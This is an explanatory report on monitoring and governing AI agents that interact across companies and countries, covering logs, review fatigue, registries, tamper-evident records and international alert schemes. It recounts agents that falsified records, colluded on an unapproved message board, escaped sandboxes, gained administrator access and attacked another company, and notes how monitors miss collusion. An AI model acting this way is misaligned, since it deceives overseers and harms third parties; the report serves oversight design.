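Failing to keep a log does more lasting harm than refusing to share one. A court, a regulator or a contract may force a company to hand over a log it has kept, provided nobody has deleted it. If there was never a log, the evidence may have disappeared when the company shut down the copy of the agent involved. Reid and colleagues propose that companies agree on shared identities and a common log before their agents start trading, the only stage when everyone still has a reason to cooperate.

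### Approvals without scrutiny

A rule that a manager must approve any order above $2,000 wouldn't have helped the hotel. Its purchasing agent put the cost at $1,000, so it would not have requested approval. Any threshold that relies on an agent's own understanding of its action can fail this way. One of Reid and colleagues' controls, under which both agents set out a deal's full terms before it becomes binding, would have worked better. The terms would have shown 4,000 towels for $20,000, which is over the limit. A cooling-off period would also have given a person time to notice the mistake before the lorry left.

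Even when a request reaches a person, their review may be a weak check. Reid and colleagues describe how reviewers come to trust a system that is usually right, tire of repeated requests and eventually approve them by reflex. Over time, reviewers can also lose the skill to judge the work. A reviewer who receives 400 requests in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, even without breaks.

IMDA recommends keeping requests short, stating the risk clearly and asking for a written reason before a person decides on a high-risk action. It also suggests showing the agent's confidence score, but this could make human review less reliable. The Australian report notes that language models often misstate their confidence, and a tired reviewer may well approve any action with a 95% confidence score.

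Companies can also measure whether reviewers are paying attention. IMDA suggests tracking how often people overrule agents and how quickly they respond. Very fast approvals are a warning sign, but a low rate of overruling is ambiguous, because the agents may be doing well or the reviewers may have stopped reading. Reid and colleagues suggest a better test: plant known errors among the real requests and count how many the reviewers catch.

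The test needs enough planted errors to be informative. If reviewers catch 12 out of 20, the best estimate of their detection rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. The test also measures only how well reviewers detect the kinds of mistake that someone thought to plant. A reviewer might spot every inflated price and still miss two agents that had started working together.

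The most practical Australian proposal is to limit how many requests each reviewer can receive. If requests exceed the limit, the system slows down, pauses less important agents or brings in more reviewers. Reviewers' workload thus becomes one of the measures that can trip a circuit breaker. The limit also makes visible the delays and extra reviewers that oversight requires, which companies that bought agents for their speed may dislike.

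### Cost, privacy and altered logs

Since all three documents are voluntary, a company that follows them may have to compete with one that doesn't. Contracts could partly solve this. A marketplace could refuse agents that don't keep logs in an agreed format, and a large buyer could require the same of its suppliers. Storing text is cheap, so most of the expense would come from agreeing on the format, changing existing software and paying people to read the logs. Small companies would probably need their software suppliers to build in the logging.

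Privacy is harder to deal with, because a log detailed enough to reconstruct an order also contains customers' names, prices and sales volumes. If competing sellers pooled such logs, they might learn each other's prices and find it easier to collude. The DRCF notes that competition law may apply when an agent exchanges commercially sensitive information with a rival. Companies could instead keep their own logs and release only the entries for one trace number after something goes wrong. They could also replace names with placeholders.

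Organisations shouldn't rely on an agent to remove sensitive information. Mireshghallah and colleagues, cited by Reid and colleagues, found that models leaked private information in about 40% of meeting summaries even when told to protect it. Newer models may do better, but ordinary software that deletes specified fields is safer.

The guidance is weakest on agents that falsify their own records. Reid and colleagues want each company to sign its part of a shared log cryptographically, so that others can detect later changes. They acknowledge that a signature commits the company to its account of an action but doesn't prove the action happened. If an agent can write a false entry before its company signs the log, the signature will make that entry look more trustworthy. This is a practical concern because OpenAI's agents falsified some of their records in July.

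Separate software should therefore write the log where the agent can't reach it. The company could also immediately send a cryptographic fingerprint of each entry to an outside party. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about a customer or a price, but if someone later changes the entry, the two will no longer match. Neither step would expose an agent whose message was logged accurately but had a hidden meaning that only another agent understood.

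## Proposals for monitoring agents across many organisations

Even if every company kept careful logs, some failures would go unnoticed, because each company sees only its own agents and the ones they deal with. Suppose 500 hotels run purchasing agents, and all the agents read the same false report of a towel shortage. Within a minute, each orders twice as many towels as usual. The wholesalers run out and prices jump, which the agents take as proof of the shortage. Yet each hotel's log shows only one sensible order. Only someone who could see orders from many hotels at once would recognise the pattern in time to stop it. Reid and colleagues identified this monitoring gap, and several groups have proposed ways to close it.

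### The Cooperative AI Foundation's memo

The broadest proposal is *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, a memo from the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation between AI systems. According to the foundation's announcement, *New Memo* (2 September 2026), the memo calls for action in five areas: identifying agents, evaluating them, monitoring them, reporting incidents and rewarding responsible behaviour. The memo draws on a Paris workshop that the foundation ran with the Brookings Institution. The workshop brought together 40 experts, according to the foundation's *When AI Agents Meet* (2026).

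Evaluation would mean testing agents together in sandboxes for conflict, collusion and adversarial influence. *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions*, by two of the foundation's staff (Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz, 2025), points to agents that testers had judged safe but that could carry out cyberattacks by dividing the work into harmless-looking subtasks. Joint tests could reveal this before release, but nobody could test every combination. Fifty agent products make 1,225 possible pairs and 19,600 groups of three, and each change to a prompt or tool would create more combinations to test.

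The foundation also wants continuous monitoring, with automatic containment that acts as fast as the agents do. India's committee suggested circuit breakers for a similar reason. Containment across many organisations, however, raises the question of who may stop another company's agent. In the towel case, a wholesaler could cap each customer's orders and a payment company could delay payments, and neither would need new legal powers. A regulator would need the data and a law that let it intervene. When the foundation published the memo, it had not settled who should carry out each of the five actions. Eight days later it held a seminar on which organisations were best placed to do so.

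Under the reporting proposal, companies would report incidents before they grew into wider failures. This is much earlier than in California and the EU, where injuries and losses trigger most reports. The Cooperative AI Foundation was particularly concerned about diffuse incidents that have no obvious point of failure, such as the towel rush (*Cooperative AI at the Athens Roundtable 2025*, 2025). No hotel would think of reporting that its agent had bought extra towels, so early reporting of such incidents depends on somebody else having noticed the pattern.

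The incentives are liability, insurance and procurement rules. Procurement is the quickest to use, because a government can refuse, without passing a law, to buy agents that lack identifiers or logs. Liability works only if a victim can find out whose agent did the damage. Insurers could charge careless companies more, but they need records of past incidents to set a price. They also risk many agents failing at once, in which case an insurer that covered all 500 hotels would receive 500 claims on the same day.

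### What a threshold would measure

The memo's title mentions thresholds, but the foundation's announcement gives none. It doesn't specify a number of agents, amount of damage or rate of messages at which anyone would have to act. Other researchers have suggested quantities that a threshold could use, mostly without saying how high to set it.

*How are AI agents used?* (2026), a survey of 177,000 software tools built for agents, proposes tracking agents' payments. Monitors would measure what share of all transactions agents make, whether those transactions are concentrated in one market or period, how closely they move together, and whether they show early signs of stress. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, argues that human-level general intelligence might first appear in a network of narrower agents, with no single moment of arrival.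 It therefore proposes tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete and looking for stable clusters of agents that exchange a great deal of information.

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) suggest that developers publish "model deployment cards", perhaps every quarter, with figures on how their models behave after release and inside the company. The figures could cover attempts to escape or collude.

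| Quantity | Who has the data | What a rise could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between agents' payments | Banks and payment companies | Many agents reacting to one signal |
| Hardest task a group can complete | Developers and outside testers | Abilities that no single agent has |
| Dense clusters of contacts | Platforms that carry agents' messages | A lasting group with its own coordinators |
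| Collusion and escape attempts per quarter | Each developer | A worsening tendency in one company's models |

The deployment card is the easiest to introduce because developers already have most of the figures, but it is too slow to contain an incident. OpenAI staff saw the agents' message board before the second quarter of 2026 ended, so that quarter's card could have mentioned it. But even a card published just two weeks after the quarter ended would have come too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face.

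A threshold on correlated behaviour could work much faster. Suppose each of the 500 hotel agents has a one in 1,000 chance of placing an unusually large order in any given minute. If the agents act independently, they place one such order every two minutes on average, and the chance of ten or more in the same minute is below one in a billion. A monitor that sees all the orders could set its alarm at ten and have almost no false alarms, but a single hotel sees only its own order and cannot run this test.

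Honest buyers don't act independently either. Hotels all order more before a holiday or when a wholesaler announces a sale. The monitor would detect that the agents' behaviour was correlated but would still have to find out why.

### Identifiers and registries

These measurements also require telling agents apart and knowing which ones share an owner. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes the mechanisms needed for this. An agent ID identifies one running copy of an agent, and identity binding links that copy to a person or company. Certification lets somebody make, check and withdraw claims about the copy, such as which tools it may use.

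Hadfield and colleagues describe a detailed design, which came out of a workshop in August 2026 with 25 people from universities, AI companies, standards bodies and regulators. It works rather like a number plate:

1. The agent's owner registers it with an independent registry, which issues an identifier that doesn't reveal the owner's name.
2. A shop that deals with the agent can ignore the identifier, check that it exists, or ask the registry for parts of the agent's profile. The profile lists the models inside the agent, the tests it has been through, what it may do and who authorised this.
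3. A neutral third party can hold the sensitive details and release them only through a legal process, if the agent has done harm.

The design has to track agents that people copy, split or merge, and work for agents that last anywhere from 20 milliseconds to 20 years. Hadfield and colleagues think companies could begin with existing and proposed protocols, without a new law or public body.

The identifiers' privacy protection makes it harder to monitor whole populations of agents. The identifiers are "pairwise", which in other identity systems means that a user shows a different one to each business. This prevents shops from pooling their records to follow a customer, but it would also prevent a monitor watching 50 shops from seeing that one owner's agents were buying in all of them. Only the registry could make that connection. The design is good for tracing one agent after it has done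 damage, but the registry would need an additional duty to look for patterns across agents.

Other proposals borrow more directly from company law. *How to Count AIs* (2026) envisions companies managed by AI agents, with a national registry of each company's cryptographic keys. An agent would sign its offer, and the other side would check the signature against the registry in milliseconds. The check would show which company is answerable for a deal, but the registry would not record the deal itself. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a tiered scheme by Werbach, in which basic registration gives each agent a unique identifier that makes it visible to the legal system. The EU's existing register records that an AI system exists and who provides it, but does not distinguish between running copies of the system.

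The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, concludes in *AI Standards for Global Impact* that a single global inventory of agents would hardly be workable as their number grows. It proposes instead that each platform keep a short record of the agents it hosts, with their owners, creation and deletion dates, degree of autonomy and connections to data. This is more realistic, but someone would still have to combine the records to see agents that interact across platforms.

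Identifiers would have helped Hugging Face less than their supporters suggest. An identifier could have told the company at once whose agents had attacked it, but those agents had a working password and so had no need to show one. A registry helps where a bank, marketplace or cloud company refuses to serve agents without an identifier. No law yet requires agents to carry an identity (Srinivasan, 2026), so businesses would have to choose to refuse them.

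### Tamper-evident logs

An identifier shows whose agent acted, but an investigator also needs a log of what the agent did that the company could not have edited afterwards. A method already used to protect websites can extend the previous proposals for fingerprinting individual log entries to millions of entries from many companies.

Browsers rely on digital certificates to check that a website is genuine. Under a system called Certificate Transparency, public logs record the certificates that authorities issue. The log's software computes a fingerprint of each entry, combines the fingerprints in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one fingerprint represents the whole log. If someone alters an old entry, the final fingerprint changes and no longer matches the copies that outsiders have saved. To prove that an entry belongs to the log, the operator supplies only the fingerprints along the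 path from that entry to the final fingerprint. A log of 80 million entries needs about 27 rounds of pairing, and *Right to History* (2026) cites research that puts the proof for a log that size at 3 kilobytes.

For agents, companies could keep the messages private and send only fingerprints of them to the shared log. A court or regulator would order a company to hand over particular messages and then check them against the log. An independent body, or several that check each other, would have to run the log, because running it in-house defeats much of the purpose. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that a log inside the operator's own systems may show tampering, but outsiders must still trust the operator.

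*AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* (Tang and Saadé, 2026) proposes that the records include an agent's origin, its permissions and the conditions in which it acted.

Cryptography cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) illustrates this with an invented firm that says a person approves every external email. The agent's log shows that a user clicked "confirm" before one email went out, and the mail server's records show that it delivered the email. But the server that issues permissions has no record of a permission covering that email, so the email broke the firm's policy. An auditor who read only the agent's log would have seen an approval and a valid signature. If the permission server had lost its records for that hour, the auditor could not have determined whether the email complied with the policy.

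Zhao proposes comparing the agent's log with a record the agent does not write. For the hotels, this could be the wholesalers' order records or the bank's payment records. In the July incident, the obvious second record was the activity log of the software store where the agents left their notes. But some of those agents gained administrator access to the store, so the second record needs as much protection as the first.

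### Coordination transparency

Registries and logs mostly help after something has gone wrong. Jeremiah Bohr's proposal for "coordination transparency" is about observing and steering agents while they interact. OwnYourAI's summary of it lists four components:

- interaction logging, which records what agents exchange;
- live monitoring of their coordination as it happens;
- intervention hooks, the points at which someone can step in;
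- boundary conditions, which limit where agents can interact.

Bohr argues that dashboards and approval buttons can create a "governance illusion", in which people appear to be in control while agents coordinate somewhere the interface doesn't show. The unapproved message board in OpenAI's tests fits this description well.

One company could install all four components for its own agents. Between companies, the platform that carries the messages is best placed to operate them, because it can both record and pause an exchange. Today's common protocols were not designed for this. Google's Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol lets one agent find another through an "agent card" and give it a task without seeing how it works inside. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) explains that this suits companies that want to keep their methods private. It leaves open how anyone would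 check large numbers of agent cards, or diagnose a failure when the task's status doesn't fully explain it.

It is also unclear what a live monitor should look for. When Mohsin and Rahman had two AI judges read agents' messages, the better judge caught only a quarter of collusion attempts. A record of which agents are in contact may be a more useful first signal than the content of their messages.

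### Published standards and drafts

Technical standards could make different companies' logs compatible, but few of those most important for agents are finished. Zhao reviewed several drafts in September 2026, including two from NIST, the US standards agency, and one from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet.

| Body | Document | Status | What it covers |
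|---|---|---|---|
| IETF | RFC 3161 | Published | Proof that a record existed at a given time |
| IETF | AIMS | Working-group draft, September 2026 | Agents' identity, permissions and audit records |
| NIST | AI 300-1 | First public draft, September 2026 | Documentation of datasets and models |
| NIST | AI 200-2 | First public draft, September 2026 | Evaluation of AI systems |
| NIST | Reports on securing AI systems | Planned, August 2026 | Security controls, including for multi-agent threats |
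| ISO/IEC | 42001 | Published | How an organisation manages its AI |
| ISO/IEC | 24970 | Draft in 2025 | Logging by AI systems |
| CEN-CENELEC | Standards to support the EU AI Act | In preparation | Duties under the Act |

The AIMS draft comes closest to what investigators of agent incidents need. It requires tamper-evident audit records and states that a click in an agent's own interface does not count as authorisation. But Zhao found that the draft's seven compulsory fields include the action an agent requested but not details such as the recipient. A log that met the draft's minimum could show that a hotel's agent placed an order without showing how many towels it ordered. In its list of security risks, OWASP, a software security organisation, does ask companies to log such details, but the list is guidance and not a standard.

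NIST's AI 300-1 covers models and datasets but leaves whole systems to future work, so even a finished version would cover little of how agents built on those models behave together. According to Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz, the European standards bodies CEN-CENELEC will write standards to replace the EU's code of practice by 2027. A community group at the World Wide Web Consortium is working on agent identity and discovery, but such groups cannot issue formal web standards.

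*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says authorities in several countries are "converging" on interactions between agents as a core risk. It cites NIST, Singapore's framework and a Chinese standards committee, TC260, whose research report lists spreading hallucinations, deadlock and overloaded resources as risks. These authorities agree on the problem, but an engineer who wanted to build compatible logs today would find more lists of threats than instructions.

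### How far the financial-market analogy goes

Many of these proposals take financial markets as their model, and their usual example is the flash crash of May 2010. In a policy brief for Mila, a Canadian AI institute, Nugteren writes that trading algorithms briefly wiped out nearly $1 trillion in market value although no individual system malfunctioned. The crash closely resembles the towel rush, in which every agent also works as intended.

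US regulators now have two kinds of protection against a repeat. If the S&P 500 share index falls by 7% or 13% in a day, exchanges normally pause trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also ordered exchanges and brokers to build a common record of every order in US shares and options, including changes and cancellations. The halt takes effect within moments, without anyone having to explain the fall first, and the record lets investigators work out the cause later. AI agents need the same combination, because nobody will understand a fast-moving incident while it is happening.

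*The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) proposes this kind of monitoring for AI in finance. Each firm would run checks alongside its models and a second layer of oversight for the whole firm. Regulators would run their own agents to look for collusion or instability in anonymised data from many firms, and independent auditors would check the rest. Finance is the most promising place to try this, because firms are already licensed and have a regulator that can demand their data. Anonymised data would be enough to detect a pattern, but the regulator would have to go back to the firms to find out who was behind it.

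The analogy with share trading is weaker outside finance. Shares trade on many venues, but each has to register and report. Agents can communicate anywhere they can leave text, including places a regulator doesn't know about and so can't collect records from. OpenAI's agents used a software store and an abandoned wiki.

The records would also be much harder to read. A share order has fixed fields for the share, the quantity and the price, so a computer can compare millions of them. Agents write in ordinary language, where a phrase like "the usual arrangement" could mean a delivery time or a fixed price. Making agents use forms for payments and orders would help, but most of what they say when negotiating or planning won't fit on a form.

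Suspending an agent is also less effective than suspending a trader, because agents can be copied. The owner of a suspended agent can start a fresh copy in seconds, whereas a suspended trader has to persuade another broker to open an account, which takes time and identity documents. A halt therefore has to apply to the owner, or to the account used to pay for the agent, which again requires a registry that links agents to people.

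Finally, monitors have no common measure of agents' activity to watch, comparable to a share price. Payments are the closest equivalent. Banks see their amounts and times, already know their customers and can freeze accounts. Hadfield and colleagues consider limiting the transactions that agents can make, but warn that very strict limits could push agents towards cryptocurrencies, which have less oversight and no way to reverse a payment.

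Tomašev and colleagues propose creating the missing exchange. Agents would trade inside a closed market, cut off from the open internet and critical infrastructure, and a person would check their outputs before these affected the outside world. This would make the analogy much more accurate, but it would also remove much of the reason for using agents, which is that they can act on the open internet without a person checking each step. The proposal also depends on agents being unable to leave the market, and OpenAI's test agents got out of the sandboxes they were intended to stay in.

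### Privacy, control and false alarms

Monitoring thousands of agents can reveal what their owners are buying, reading and planning, including their medical appointments and legal letters. Holding the contents in escrow reduces this danger, as does monitoring only times, amounts and contacts. But even those details can be revealing, since regular payments to a cancer clinic suggest that someone is being treated there. The stock market's record raised the same privacy objection. In 2025 the SEC let brokers stop submitting individual customers' names, addresses and birth years, which regulators can request from the broker when they need them. This is a reasonable model for agents, though it slows each investigation.

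Whoever controls the logs would have considerable power. A marketplace could use them to study its competitors, and a government could use them to watch its critics. The logs would also attract hackers, including AI agents. Kurshan and colleagues recommend spreading oversight among several independent bodies, so that an attacker who takes over a few parts cannot disable the rest. Shared fingerprint logs help because the body that holds the fingerprints never holds the messages. But detecting a pattern across companies requires combining their data, which is harder when control is split. A narrow monitor for one purpose, such as payments, seems a better compromise than a log of everything agents do.

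Criminals will not register their agents, and Hadfield and colleagues warn that some agents might eventually run with no human owner. Reid and colleagues leave out that case, since their framework assumes that an organisation governs at least one agent in every interaction. Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz compare agent identifiers to the transponders that broadcast a ship's position. A coastguard can still find a ship by radar if it switches its transponder off, but an online agent without an identifier can look just like a person. Banks and cloud companies can refuse to serve unidentified agents in high-risk transactions, which would hinder those agents but not reveal them. These schemes are therefore likely to work better against accidents among law-abiding companies than against deliberate attacks.

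False alarms would be common, because honest agents often do the same thing at the same time. How many false alarms are tolerable depends on what each one costs. Suppose an unchecked towel rush would cost the hotels $1 million, a ten-minute pause would prevent it, and pausing honest orders would cost $5,000. The pause is then worth making if the chance that the alarm is real is at least 0.5%, or about one in 200. If the only available response were to stop all orders for a day, and doing so in a false alarm cost $500,000, at least one alarm in three would have to be real. An automatic system should therefore begin with short, easily reversed delays and leave longer shutdowns to a person who has had time to look at the records.

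## Alerts and commitments between countries

Even a monitor that covered every company in one country could not track agents once they acted on computers abroad. Authorities in those countries would need someone to alert them, and so far most alerts have come from developers that chose to send them. CERT-In learned of the intrusions in India this way, and Australia's prime minister complained that OpenAI had taken too long to disclose an intrusion in Australia.

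### One incident in three countries

Suppose a developer in California is testing a group of agents. The agents find a leaked password, enter a Dutch hosting company's servers and delete appointment records belonging to clinics in India. Some patients miss treatment and become seriously ill.

| Authority | Who might tell it | What it would hear |
|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services | The developer, within 15 days, if it decides that the patients' injuries make this a critical safety incident | A short description and the reasons the event qualifies |
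| EU's AI Office | The developer, within five days, if it follows the code and accepts that EU rules cover its tests | The chain of events, the victim and the probable cause |
| Dutch cybersecurity authorities | The hosting company | An unknown attacker used a stolen password |
| CERT-In | The clinics, within six hours of noticing | Patients' records have disappeared |

CERT-In, India's cyber incident response agency, would probably be the first to hear about the incident but would have the least information about it. The developer knows whose agents were involved, but may not know that the files belonged to Indian clinics, because only the hosting company has the customer list. California's law lets officials pass a report to the federal government, but doesn't mention foreign governments.

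Coordination makes this harder. If the agents had planned the break-in on a public website, as OpenAI's agents used a German wiki, the best record of their plans might be in a fourth country. An investigator who found only that website would see agents making plans but would not know who ran them or whom they were attacking.

For one government to warn another reliably, the two need to agree on which office calls which, what kind of event requires a call, and how soon the call must be made.

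### The scientific reports

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February, is the closest thing governments have to a shared account of the danger. The countries that nominated advisers include China and India but not the United States.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining it is "extremely costly or impossible". The previous edition's definition required that there be no clear way to regain control, so the new wording also covers cases where people could regain it, but only with severe losses. Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems could not yet cause such a loss of control. Agents failed at long tasks, and had disabled oversight or copied themselves only in laboratory tests.

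Some experts thought human extinction plausible, while others expected that AI would never become capable enough to cause it or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different assumptions about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will use them.

They discuss interacting agents in a separate chapter on reliability, and report little evidence so far of collusion, or of cascades and shared failures in deployed systems. This separation now looks like a mistake, because the agents' cooperation was a large part of how they escaped control in the July attack. A government that classed "multi-agent failure" as a reliability problem might not have treated it as urgent.

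Events in July also made some of the February findings out of date. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that Bengio co-chairs, published its first brief on the attack on 21 September. In the panel's announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio says researchers had long warned about the combination of a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. He says all three had now occurred together outside a laboratory. The panel also warned that a local failure could spread across national borders.

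The panel considers control lost when people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. This can happen without the disaster described in February. The panel doesn't predict a severe loss of control, but it doesn't take the uncertainty about one as a sign that agents will stay controllable.

In the February report, Bengio and colleagues found it hard to say how likely a model must be to undermine control before mandatory measures are justified. Neither group was trying to set up an alert system, but an alert triggered by that likelihood would lead to long arguments when countries need to act quickly. The report also lists three features of an agent's surroundings that affect the danger: how critical the systems around it are, what it can reach and what it has permission to do. An operator can check these quickly, so "the agents entered another company's servers without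 permission" is a much better trigger than "the agents may be escaping control".

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted about 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers in Paris and online. Some of them signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries as signers: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also lists ten companies and four civil-society groups, and says others could still join. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), posted the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK, but leaves out the civil-society groups and one company, Sakana AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are on both lists.

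*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the talks. The American absence matters most for alerts, because the US government is well placed to learn first about an incident at OpenAI or Anthropic. The two companies could still warn the French or British government directly. India is on neither list, so the clinics in the example might get no warning even if the signers' alerts worked perfectly.

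The signers commit to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems", but they are less firm on the details. They "recognize the value" of classifying incidents in the same way and sharing timely information, including between governments, and will explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

The most promising part of the Call is what its signers want to share, which includes "AI control incidents" and "material precursor signals of serious harm". A government could therefore send a warning before anyone was harmed. OpenAI's message board in June would fit, although it fell below California's threshold and probably outside the EU's definition of a serious incident. But the Call doesn't define "material", and the OpenAI staff who let the test continue would probably not have called the board material. The Call also sets no deadline beyond "timely" and creates no new channel,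 and nobody has named the offices that would send and receive the warnings.

The declaration's promise of outside testing is also loose. Developers will support independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices, so a company that now refuses outside testing could claim to be complying. A firmer passage commits signers to strict compliance with safety standards and to independent evaluation, but it applies only if national authorities have set or recognised such standards. The signers will also publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. That could help countries compare tests of how agents behave in groups if the evaluations include such tests, but the declaration doesn't mention agents or their interactions.

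Developers also promise to be able to shut down models during training and internal use. This is a real gain because the July attack came from an internal test, and lawyers still disagree about whether EU law covers such tests. But the promise covers only operations "within their control". A developer can switch off its own computers, but it may not be able to stop a program that its agents have left running on someone else's. In July, Hugging Face itself shut the last agents out of its servers.

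Macron defended the Call by arguing that AI already poses real risks to collective security and that countries have to act together. He said the talks had produced commitments from everyone on independent public assessment, faster alerts and developers' responsibility. The French safety group CeSIA replied that the Call is too weak, and Stanciuc points out that it sets no shared limits on risk.

CeSIA is right that promises this vague are almost impossible to break. But the lack of shared risk limits matters less for alerts than for deciding which models a company may release. The Dutch and Indian governments don't need to agree on how dangerous a model may be before one tells the other that AI agents have deleted clinic records. They need a contact list and a deadline in hours for sending alerts, which are much easier to negotiate than shared risk limits.

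In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reports that France did not sign. An oversight body could become the missing channel, but it is only a suggestion so far. The UK wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). That would bring in the United States, China and India, but a larger group will probably take longer to agree on a deadline.

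### China's position

China did not join the Paris Call, but its official documents also treat loss of control as a serious risk. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which Chinese cybersecurity bodies published in September 2025, includes preventing loss of control among its principles. It says a future system might acquire resources on its own, copy itself and compete with people for power, and it calls for AI to remain under human control. The framework is guidance, not law. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites a different document with a similar name, the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, which the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2026.

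On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). That month, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, said that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival.

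The essay is good evidence that the subject has reached senior levels of the party, since Qiushi is an authoritative outlet, but it shows little about what China would do in an emergency. Neither the framework nor the essay obliges a Chinese official to call a foreign counterpart. Standards for the life cycle of AI systems could improve monitoring inside China without creating that obligation.

China's leading developers also publish many of their models for anyone to download. If someone in Brazil ran agents on a downloaded Chinese model and the agents attacked a company in Kenya, the developer would have no logs and might learn of the attack from the news. The warning would have to come from Brazil or Kenya. An agreement between the few countries that build frontier models would therefore miss some incidents, even if those countries fully complied.

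### The United Nations and the OECD

On 23 November 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The deadline is for agreeing the framework. Countries would have to decide in the negotiations whether one government must warn another, and how soon.

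The UN's main advantage is that the United States, China and India are all members. It is less certain that the UN can act quickly. Its scientific panel published its brief ten weeks after the agents first took data from Hugging Face, which is quick for a panel of 40 experts and useful for learning lessons, but far too slow for a warning.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, has worked on the narrower problem of making different countries' incident records comparable. *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025) proposes 29 criteria for describing an incident. Common fields might let somebody match the Indian clinics' missing records with the Dutch company's break-in. The OECD also has a separate term, "AI hazard", for an event that could plausibly lead to harm, which would cover agents that had begun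 to communicate without permission. But each country still decides which events companies must report, and a common form doesn't require officials to send reports abroad or set a deadline for doing so.

### What a working alert would require

The UN panel suggests building on experience with incident reporting in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity. The International Health Regulations are an especially close precedent. They require every country to keep an office that the World Health Organization (WHO) can reach at any hour. After learning of a worrying event, a government has 48 hours to assess it, and then 24 hours to notify the WHO if the event could become an international emergency.

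Officials decide whether to report an event by asking whether its impact on public health is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread to other countries, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to at least two of these questions is yes, the government must report the event, so it may have to report a strange outbreak before it knows how many people will fall ill.

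A similar test would have worked reasonably well on OpenAI's message board, because communication between supposedly isolated agents was unexpected and agents that could reach the internet could affect computers abroad. If OpenAI had told the US government about the board on 27 June and the government had followed the health timetable, an international body would have been notified by 30 June, well before the attack.

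But the timetable starts only when a government knows, and no law clearly required OpenAI to tell a government in June. If the Paris signers want to alert each other to precursors, they first have to require companies to report them to national governments.

Countries have delayed reporting outbreaks because they feared losing trade and tourists, so the health regulations also let the WHO act on reports from other sources and ask the country concerned to verify them. A government might similarly withhold an alert to protect a leading AI company, or to keep a software flaw secret so that its spies can use it. An AI body would need the same power as the WHO, so that a Dutch hosting company or an Indian clinic could start an alert if California had not sent one.
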